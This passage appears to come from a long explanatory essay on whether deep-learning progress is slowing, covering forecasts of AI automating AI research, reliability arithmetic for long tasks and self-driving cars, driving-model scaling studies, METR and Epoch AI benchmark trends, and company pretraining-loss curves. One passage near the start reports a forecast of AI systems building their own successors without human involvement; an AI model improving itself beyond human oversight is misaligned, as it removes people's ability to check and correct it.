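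Some people at the leading companies expect AI's contribution to AI research to matter soon. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, alongside OpenAI's figures for its models' falling pretraining loss. Two Chinese-language reports describe his forecast. Huxiu reports a possible "avalanche" of progress in deep learning research around 2027, while Jiemian News's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes unified industry AI safety standards* (2026) ties the forecast to a breakthrough in pretraining. These accounts are compatible if AI researchers find better ways to pretrain the next models. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a more than 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

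Pachocki and Clark have seen evidence that outsiders have not, but they also work for companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Pachocki's forecast has a date, unlike Piekniewski's prediction of an AI winter. Pachocki has been promising larger gains for some time. He told reporters at the release of GPT-5.5 to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. But he also wants developers to slow down until they can agree on safety standards, and he expects doubts about monitoring AI to hold back progress more and more.

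### Objections and replies

The gains may extend only to tasks whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning and choosing the best of many attempts both require a way to check answers. Epoch AI found that progress sped up mainly on tests of programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. Pachocki concedes that current algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

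People who expect progress to continue or speed up have two replies. First, developers are extending RL to longer tasks that are harder to check, which Pachocki discussed in a 2026 podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. Second, much of AI research can itself be checked, since researchers can measure whether a change to the training method lowers the loss. The loop of AI improving AI could therefore run for some time on checkable work alone.

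This second reply is persuasive about AI research but much less so about cars. A simulator can detect a collision automatically, but it cannot establish that its pedestrians behave like real ones. Even on easily checked software tasks, reliability lags behind ability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the 50%-success time horizon for such tasks, as of 1 March 2026, between a month and several years of human work. The author thought the horizon was much shorter at a 90% success rate, which still means one failure in ten.

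Sceptics can also attribute the speed-up at Anthropic to the company catching up on reinforcement learning, an older technique. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, and catching up would produce the same jump without any feedback loop. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other developers. METR suggests that the tests may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

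The main evidence against a single jump comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at a model called Mythos, with the same trend before and after. The internal models continued along the faster trend, which makes a lasting change more likely. But catching up could itself take a year or more, and the faster period has lasted only about that long. For the industry as a whole, 1.4 is a better guide than 2.

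A more general objection is that past success in finding new sources of gains doesn't guarantee that another will be found. Supporters can answer that companies often have a new source working internally long before the public sees it. OpenAI got its first convincing results with reasoning models in mid-2023, more than a year before it released one, so anyone watching only public models would have missed this progress while the older source of gains seemed to be fading. This is a good reason to distrust announcements of a plateau, but it doesn't show that companies already have a successor to today's methods.

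The sources are also less independent than the argument suggests, because pretraining, RL, long reasoning and research experiments all use compute. Pachocki himself credits growing compute for most of the progress so far. A developer who exhausts one method can switch to another, but a shortage of chips or electricity would weaken all of them. AI researchers might then make up the difference by finding more efficient algorithms. That would require extra labour to produce results without extra compute, the stage of the loop Davidson is least sure about.

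## The case that rare failures set the pace in safety-critical uses

A system can improve quickly on average and still be unfit to work unsupervised, because its remaining failures are rare, varied and expensive to find. People who hold this view expect safety-critical uses to arrive late whether or not deep learning is slowing, because a driverless car has to go millions of miles between serious mistakes.

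Andrej Karpathy formed this view while leading Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled thinking that self-driving was very close after a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014. He calls the work that followed a "march of nines", in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy estimates that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years, and he says more remain.

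Demonstrations mislead because they are short. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 miles, a ten-mile demonstration will still be free of dangerous mistakes about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Human drivers travel roughly 100 million miles for each death, a million times the distance between this car's mistakes. Most dangerous mistakes don't kill anyone, so the real gap is smaller, but a passenger on a short ride couldn't detect it.

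### What each nine costs

Suppose the failure rate F falls with the amount of training data D according to a power law:

F ∝ D^(−a)

To cut F tenfold, developers have to multiply the data by 10^(1/a). The cost depends heavily on the exponent a.

| Exponent a | Data for one more nine | For two more | For three more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1 million times |
| 0.4 | about 320 times | 100,000 times | about 32 million times |
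| 0.25 | 10,000 times | 100 million times | 1 trillion times |

An exponent of 0.5 corresponds to the theoretical minimum that Thompson and colleagues used. If the law also has a floor above the failure rate a use requires, no amount of data will be enough.

Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work seems less demanding than this table, in which each nine takes the same multiple of data. With a = 0.5, a developer who starts with a million miles needs 99 million more for the next nine and 9.9 billion more for the one after. Both can hold as long as fleets, computers and simulators keep growing exponentially, so that each hundredfold increase in data takes about as much effort as the last. If that growth stopped, the next nine would take far more work than the one before. Engineers can also do better than the power law by finding the cause of a failure and fixing it directly,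 and Karpathy describes much of the work as patching "pockets of behavior" this way.

### Small errors over long tasks

Reliability also matters for any job made of many steps. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task a system can complete with a chosen probability s:

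H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Pessimists use this arithmetic to argue that long tasks are hopeless, while Sinha and colleagues use it to argue that apparent diminishing returns can hide rapid progress. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. Both readings are correct, but they assume different standards of success. A system with 99.9% accuracy per step can attempt almost 700 steps if a 50% chance of completing the task is acceptable, but only ten if the user needs a 99% chance.

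The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple task. They gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time when it had to answer without reasoning first. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors when they could see their earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

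Real tasks are less uniform. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human explained METR's early results well. He withdrew that model in February 2026, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts Gus Hamilton's analysis, in which the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than a constant rate implies, and worse on very short ones.

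The correction matters most at high reliability. If a model completes ten-hour tasks half the time and its failure rate is constant, it would complete nine-minute tasks 99% of the time. With the declining failure rate Hamilton typically found, it would reach 99% only on tasks about half a minute long. Another curve that fits the data slightly better gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right, and that performance at 99% reliability is deeply uncertain. METR could not measure it directly, because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, had too few tasks to estimate success rates as high as 95% with confidence.

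That paper does contain some evidence that reliability is improving as fast as ability. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, but they doubled about as fast, every 204 days compared with every 207. However, 80% is a modest standard, and the result doesn't extend to the 99.9% or more that safety-critical uses require.

Hamilton's curve also cannot show how risk changes within one task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a set of tasks can produce the same declining curve even if each task has its own constant failure rate, because successes on long tasks come increasingly from the easy ones. Zhao then gave two reasoning models the same opening steps in a shorter and a longer version of a task. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps requested lowered accuracy on those opening steps. Most of the effect may have come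 from the longer lists in the prompt, not from the extra work. Even so, a developer who measures reliability on short tasks can't assume that the same steps will be as reliable in a long one.

### Rarer failures and more predictable ones

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan apply this view to AI agents in general. In *New Paper*, a 2026 blog post, they write that an agent working on its own where stakes are high needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before its unpredictability stops mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level. Like Karpathy, they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

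Their evidence comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They gave the models 165 research and web-browsing tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately caused faults in the tools, and asked each model how confident it was in its result. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

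Reliability has an unusual meaning here. One of the study's twelve measures, outcome consistency, scores each task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. Imagine two agents that each complete 90% of their work. One always succeeds at nine kinds of task and always fails at a tenth, so it scores 1 on every task. Its users can learn to keep the tenth kind away from it. The other has a 90% chance of success on every task and scores 0.64, and its users can never tell which result will be wrong.

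Agents fail less often than before, but the score has stayed flat because these measures largely exclude accuracy and the failures have become only slightly easier to anticipate. Agents' stated confidence now matches their average success rate better, but on GAIA they have become no better at telling which answers are wrong. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score so that an average could not hide severe failures. On the separate safety measure, the most recent models broke markedly fewer rules. The study used only two benchmarks and one software set-up for each. It is decent evidence that greater ability doesn't automatically make failures predictable, but it provides little evidence about how quickly a car's failure rate can fall.

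### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), two driving researchers at the University of Michigan, explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* why the last failures might be unusually hard to train away. Each step in training a network averages the corrections computed from many examples. If only one example in a million contains anything useful about avoiding crashes, the other 999,999 add noise but no information. Under their assumptions, the variance of the average is at least a million times what it would be if training could ignore the uninformative examples. Developers would then need a million times as many examples to get an equally clear signal.

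To learn what separates a good response from a bad one, the network needs examples of near misses as well as crashes. Someone has to pick these moments out of the recordings, and even a drive that ends in a crash may be uneventful until its last few seconds.

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many situations that are each rare but together cause a large share of failures. If a car can't handle a thousand kinds of hazard, and each turns up once every 10 million miles, together they cause a failure every 10,000 miles. Fixing one of them lowers the failure rate by only 0.1%, and recording a hundred examples of it takes about a billion miles of driving. A method that handles many hazards at once is therefore much more valuable than many individual fixes, and the value of larger models depends on whether they provide such a method.

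Liu and Feng assume that ordinary driving contributes nothing, on average, to learning about safety. That assumption is too strict, because ordinary miles contain plenty of information about how pedestrians walk and how long cars take to stop. They also wrote that no level 4 vehicles were commercially available, but Waymo had opened its Phoenix service almost two years earlier, despite the rarity of safety-critical events.

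### Two ways to test a driving model

Developers can measure a driving model's errors in two ways. In an open-loop test, they feed it a recorded drive and compare the path it predicts with the one the human driver took. The recording is fixed, so the model's mistakes don't affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, and its next input depends on where the car ends up.

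If a model always steers slightly too far to the right, an open-loop test records a small error each time, because the recording keeps putting the car back in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up until the car leaves the road. As it drifts, the car reaches positions that careful human drivers never got into, so the training data has no examples of how to recover. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift.

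Waymo published the larger of the two scaling studies discussed here, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). It covers 84 transformers with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, trained on 447,000 hours, or 5.6 million miles, of driving by human safety drivers. The models received a description of the road, the traffic lights and the last five seconds of movement, rather than raw camera images. From this, they predicted how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds, generating the movement step by step, much as a language model generates text.

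Loss fell with compute along a power law, as it does for language models, although the curve fitted much better with a constant floor added. For a given compute budget C, the best number of parameters N and of training examples D grew as

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

Ten times the compute therefore calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as much data. Baniodeh and colleagues say that model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as the dataset, by which they mean the ratio of the two exponents. The best models were also about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same compute, which helps because a driving model has to run on board the car.

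Baniodeh and colleagues tested closed-loop driving by giving each model brief extra training to follow a route, then running it in 30-second simulations. Some of the surrounding traffic replayed recordings, and some reacted to the car. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or travelled significantly more or less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose, on a curve similar to the one for loss. This is encouraging because earlier comparisons of different driving models had often found that better predictions did not produce better driving. But the failure count combines collisions with differences in distance, so it doesn't establish how fast collisions alone fell. The team also cautions that its compute budgets span too narrow a range to establish a law for these driving measures.

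Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a simpler network that turned camera images directly into a planned path for the next three seconds. They repeatedly doubled the training data, from 16 hours to 8,192, using recordings from more than ten countries. Their main open-loop measure was the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions after three seconds.

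That error fell with an exponent of about 0.4 towards a floor at more than half of its starting value. Near the floor, even small gains required much more data. Naumann and colleagues estimated that, from 8,192 hours, a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. These figures may be too low, because when the team fitted the curve to smaller datasets, it predicted that the model would need only 4,793 hours to reach the error it actually reached with 8,192.

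Part of the limit came from the model's size. A larger network, with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million, matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less. *STELLAR* (2026) found that enlarging vision networks that detect objects around a car always lowered the loss, but helped less as the dataset grew, possibly because researchers had enlarged only one part of the network. A curve that flattens for one model may therefore reflect a poor balance between model and data, which developers can fix.

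In NVIDIA's closed-loop test, the car had to stay on a simulated highway with little traffic. A larger model did not help. The average distance the car drove before leaving the road rose until the training data reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre, even though the open-loop error kept falling throughout. Naumann and colleagues partly blame covariate shift, and suggest adding examples in which the car recovers from a bad position, or training the model in the simulator.

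The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Waymo used more than 50 times as much driving data and gave its model a ready-made description of the scene and a history of recent movement. NVIDIA's network had to interpret images of single moments, and the simulator's images differ from real ones. A car that leaves an almost empty highway every kilometre is also far from being a commercial product. The plateau is good evidence that a falling open-loop error can't replace a driving test, but weak evidence that driving models in general have stopped improving.

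### From average error to rare events

Neither study measured the failures that injure people, which barely affect an average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 contains a serious hazard, and the model's error there is ten times its error on ordinary miles. If training halves the error on ordinary miles but doesn't reduce it on hazardous ones, the overall error falls by 49.95%. A developer looking only at the average would see almost the same result as if training had halved the error everywhere.

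Waymo's dataset of 5.6 million miles was large for research, but too small to cover the long tail of rare hazards. If a thousand hazards each turned up once every 10 million miles, as in the example above, about 570 of them would not appear in the dataset at all. A model can still handle a hazard it has never seen if it has learned something more general, such as giving way to anything that moves unpredictably. Supporters of scaling can reasonably hope for this, since language models became able to answer questions nobody had written down before. Patel similarly suggested to Karpathy that current models already have the common sense that early driving systems had to learn from scratch. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because those models still make many mistakes.

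Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained driving models on growing numbers of recorded scenes and tested them in a simulator. As in Waymo's study, the closed-loop scores improved smoothly with data before levelling off. To examine what the models had learned about the traffic around them, the researchers then used a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict another vehicle's future position from the network's internal activity.

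With more data, the models got better at ignoring distant vehicles that didn't matter, but improved less at singling out the one that did. In simulated near-collisions, information about the critical vehicle appeared too late to be of much use. The models also drove worse when Jeon and colleagues removed surrounding vehicles, which should have made driving easier. This suggests that the models partly relied on other traffic as an accidental cue. When the researchers corrected the mistaken predictions inside the network, its planned path became safer, so late recognition was at least partly responsible for the bad plans.

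This is the clearest evidence here that a model can improve on average without improving in dangerous moments. However, it comes from research models, and the largest dataset held about 90,000 nine-second scenes, or 225 hours of driving. A linear probe can also miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. Companies with millions of miles of driving data may have overcome this problem. To prove it, they would have to plot severe failures separately against data or compute, or show a low rate of serious crashes on real roads, because a smooth closed-loop curve would not be enough.

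### Reliability without a better model

Safety engineers can reply that passengers depend on the whole car, which can be more reliable than the model that drives it. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that a less capable system can be highly reliable within the conditions it was built for. Redundancy, simulation and fallback behaviour can all improve reliability without waiting for a better network.

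Redundancy means adding a second system that can catch the first one's mistakes, such as a radar that triggers the brakes when the cameras miss an obstacle. If each system misses a hazard once in 1,000 times and their misses are independent, both miss it once in a million times. The second system then adds three nines, which would take at least a million times the data under the power law above. But the misses are rarely independent. Two copies of one neural network, for example, would share so many misses that the second would add almost nothing. If 5% of the misses share a cause, such as heavy fog or the same gap in the training data, both systems fail about once in 20,000 times, and the second adds little more than one nine.

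Simulation addresses the shortage of examples. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) proposes estimating how often, in normal traffic, a car would come within a dangerously short time of a collision. It rejects trying to prove that the car always behaves correctly, because nobody can define "correct" in advance. For example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Engineers can make the estimate efficiently by simulating dangerous traffic more often than it occurs. If a situation arises in one drive in a million, they can simulate it in one drive in ten and count each resulting failure as a hundred-thousandth of one. They can also train on such cases. Jeon and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which adding rare scenarios to the training data helped more than adding randomly chosen ones.

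To simulate rare situations, engineers need to know what they are and how often they happen. Liu and Feng point out that a car trained in a simulator with too many reckless drivers becomes overly cautious, while one trained with too few is unprepared for them. They add that most methods of this kind work only for short scenes with few other road users. Simulation is therefore strongest on hazards that engineers have already identified, and many rare hazards are still unidentified.

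Fallback behaviour can help even with a hazard that nobody foresaw. A car that detects it is in trouble can slow down, stop, or ask a remote worker for help. If it recognizes 99% of its coming failures early enough to stop safely, it gains two nines of reliability with the same driving model. But too many false alarms would make the service useless, and stopping in fast traffic can cause a crash.

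For a car, it matters whether failures can be predicted, and the evidence so far is mixed. Language-model agents are poor at telling which of their answers are wrong, but a car has other warning signs, such as conflicting sensor readings or a road that doesn't match the map. Jeon and colleagues found late recognition, which is more worrying because a fallback that depends on the driving model's predictions would also start too late. A separate monitor would have to trigger the fallback.

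Remote workers can deal with many of the situations that leave a car stuck. Karpathy suspects that driverless services rely on them more than passengers realize, and that companies have moved some of the human work out of sight rather than eliminating it all, though he says he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. Remote workers have time to help a car that has already stopped, but they can't respond fast enough when a child runs into the road, so the car has to brake on its own.

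## Whether measured progress is slowing

Researchers track the pace of deep learning most closely in language models. They either score finished models on tasks or measure the pretrained base model's error in predicting text, called pretraining loss. By both measures, models improved at least as fast in 2026 as in the two years before. Task scores began to rise faster in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved from 2023 until early 2026 and then fell steeply.

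### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The ECI can compare models that took different benchmarks. It relies on item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardized exams, in which analysts estimate every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty together. Epoch AI uses the same approach for a smaller index of mathematical ability, where the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

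P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly half the time. A model one unit better does so 73% of the time, and a model two units better 88%. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 150.

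The ECI can still measure progress after models master one benchmark, as long as it includes harder ones. But its units are hard to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. Nobody can convert ten points into hours of work saved. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI put GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, at 152, with a confidence interval from 149 to 157. At 14 points a year, that interval spans about seven months of progress, so a slowdown lasting only a few months would be hard to detect.

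The best score can also stay flat for a while without a lasting slowdown. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long as four months. At the start of 2024, the best score had not risen since GPT-4's release, but progress sped up less than a year later.

In its April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI tested four metrics for a speed-up: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, the mathematics index, and results from WeirdML, a benchmark on which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI put the time horizon on a logarithmic scale so that steady doubling would appear as a straight line.

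Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. The simplest was a straight line, meaning constant progress. Two others let the slope change, one when reasoning models arrived and the other at whatever date fitted best. The remaining five bent upwards, and the steepest, a hyperbola, reached infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve usually fits past data better even if it predicts badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on results later than those used to fit it. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and measured its error on later scores. It then added one more result, refitted the curve and repeated the test. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI's broad conclusions also held under all four other ways of choosing the data that it tried, such as counting only record-setting models or only the main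 numbered releases from three companies.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. For any single metric, though, several of the upward-bending curves predicted about as well as the two lines. Two straight lines imply faster but steady progress, while a hyperbola implies explosive growth. Epoch AI therefore concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

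None of the eight candidate curves was an S-curve, so Epoch AI did not compare steady progress with the levelling off that Ge and colleagues propose. The test could still have detected a slowdown, because two of the candidates could change to a gentler slope. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, because it has a separate line for reasoning models, which nobody could have fitted in June 2024, three months before the first one appeared.

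WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. If its explanation about training is right, the speed-up elsewhere came partly from letting models make more attempts and use tools, which helps least in uses like driving.

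The agreement among the three metrics is also weaker evidence than it appears, because all three draw heavily on programming and mathematics and may share a bias.

### Time horizons at the edge of their range

METR's time horizon expresses ability in a familiar unit, time. Each of METR's software tasks comes with a program to score the result. METR paid software engineers to attempt the tasks, typically collecting about four attempts per task. It discarded failed attempts and averaged the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, it had too few usable attempts and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

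METR then ran each AI system on the tasks several times and fitted a curve relating its success rate p to the human time t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). GPT-4's α/β was about 2, which gives a horizon of about 4 minutes. Each doubling of the horizon adds 1 to that ratio. METR doesn't use a model's release date in this calculation, so it has not assumed the exponential growth on its chart. Nguyen and Fithian confirm that the growth comes from the data.

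They question whether the chart measures time. They built statistical models in which difficulty need not rise steadily with human time, and tested them on task families left out of the fit. Their models predicted success better than METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures they tried, mostly because the predictions were better for older systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability at the software tasks, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's chart, and were closer to it than their corrected time horizons were. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on these tasks well, even though its labels in minutes and hours are less trustworthy.

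Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined the human completion times. It allowed for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people tried, and estimated times for tasks nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between two engineers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

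Such an error does not change the trend because it multiplies every horizon by the same amount. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thought, a rise from one hour to four becomes a rise from two hours to eight, which is still two doublings. Only an error that grows with task length can change the pace. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger engineers, though this can't be checked with the public data. Those engineers would finish faster than typical ones, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are and METR's chart would understate recent progress.

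By early 2026 METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks. In January Ajeya Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly exhausted the test. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. METR therefore could not have distinguished a model from its successor a year later, let alone detected a change of pace.

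METR responded with updated tests on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that take people much longer and open-ended tasks that require judgment, and reported that progress was becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

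Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in ability, but METR has not repeated such tasks over several years, so nobody can yet tell whether the gap is growing or closing.

### Three flat years at OpenAI

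Researchers can use pretraining loss to check whether progress is slowing without needing a supply of hard tasks. They give the model a text and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token (a word or part of a word). They then average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this average is the log-perplexity OpenAI reports.

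OpenAI's figures of 22 November cover 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 and one unreleased model. OpenAI tested them all on the same material from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training data. In the accompanying essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to track the loss and agree on common limits to it.

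overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. More recent models have gone below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Converted back into probabilities, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance (e^(−0.99) ≈ 0.37), GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the mathematical model gave it 47%.

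The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

People who said at the time that pretraining had stalled were therefore right about OpenAI. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The following August, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps. Yet overall ability was improving faster. In the same post, Greenblatt found that time horizons were doubling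 every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically.

OpenAI's chart doesn't show whether the method itself had stopped responding to scale, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka says he would still like to see the loss plotted against training compute. A flat loss would be a true plateau if OpenAI had used far more compute for pretraining, but any scaling law would predict one if compute had barely increased.

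Greenblatt counted GPT-5 among the much bigger training runs, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, treats it as common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. GPT-4.5 provides some evidence for gw's account. Its loss was about 0.876, compared with about 0.904 for GPT-4o, so a larger model did predict better when OpenAI managed to train one.

Anthropic's record also counts against a general limit on pretraining. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, released a similar series in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In an update described in Techkoll's Swedish-language article *METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures* (2026), METR observed that Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. If pretraining had stopped yielding gains in 2023, Anthropic's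 loss should have flattened too.

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. That is enough here because the argument depends on whether each curve kept falling.

### The drop in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis written with Tom Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from about four to ten times, depending on the fitting method.

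The sevenfold figure is so high largely because the average before 2026 includes years with little change. Nearly all the decline before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, which would make that a fall of 0.08 in one year. The pace in 2026 was therefore about twice that of OpenAI's last period of rapid pretraining progress.

This fits the explanation that gw considers the strongest so far. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date coincides with the bend in METR's chart. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and then used computing power that had since become available to train several larger models in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four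 months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were long enough for this. This account can explain the bend without assuming that AI systems helped do the research.

A rough calculation supports gw. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026, an average of about 0.04 a year, which is half the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Over the stall and recovery together, OpenAI's pretraining has progressed at an unremarkable pace.

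METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, although the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Catching up after a stall explains why OpenAI's loss fell more sharply, but not why Anthropic, which hadn't stalled, sped up at all. Jiqizhixin's *Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that Anthropic's series includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. So something besides OpenAI's backlog probably sped up progress too, whether new methods, more compute or AI's help with research.

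Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI tested its models on code, which developers have used more heavily in training recent models. A model can get better at predicting code by seeing more of it, without becoming more intelligent in general. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve but accepts that it is possible.

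Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides a partial test of Ord's explanation. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The test texts were all newer than the models' training data and included web pages and miscellaneous writing as well as code. Losses on three mixtures of these texts were closely correlated, and the choice of mixture did not change the main result. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because OpenAI's recent models may favour code more than those 19 do.

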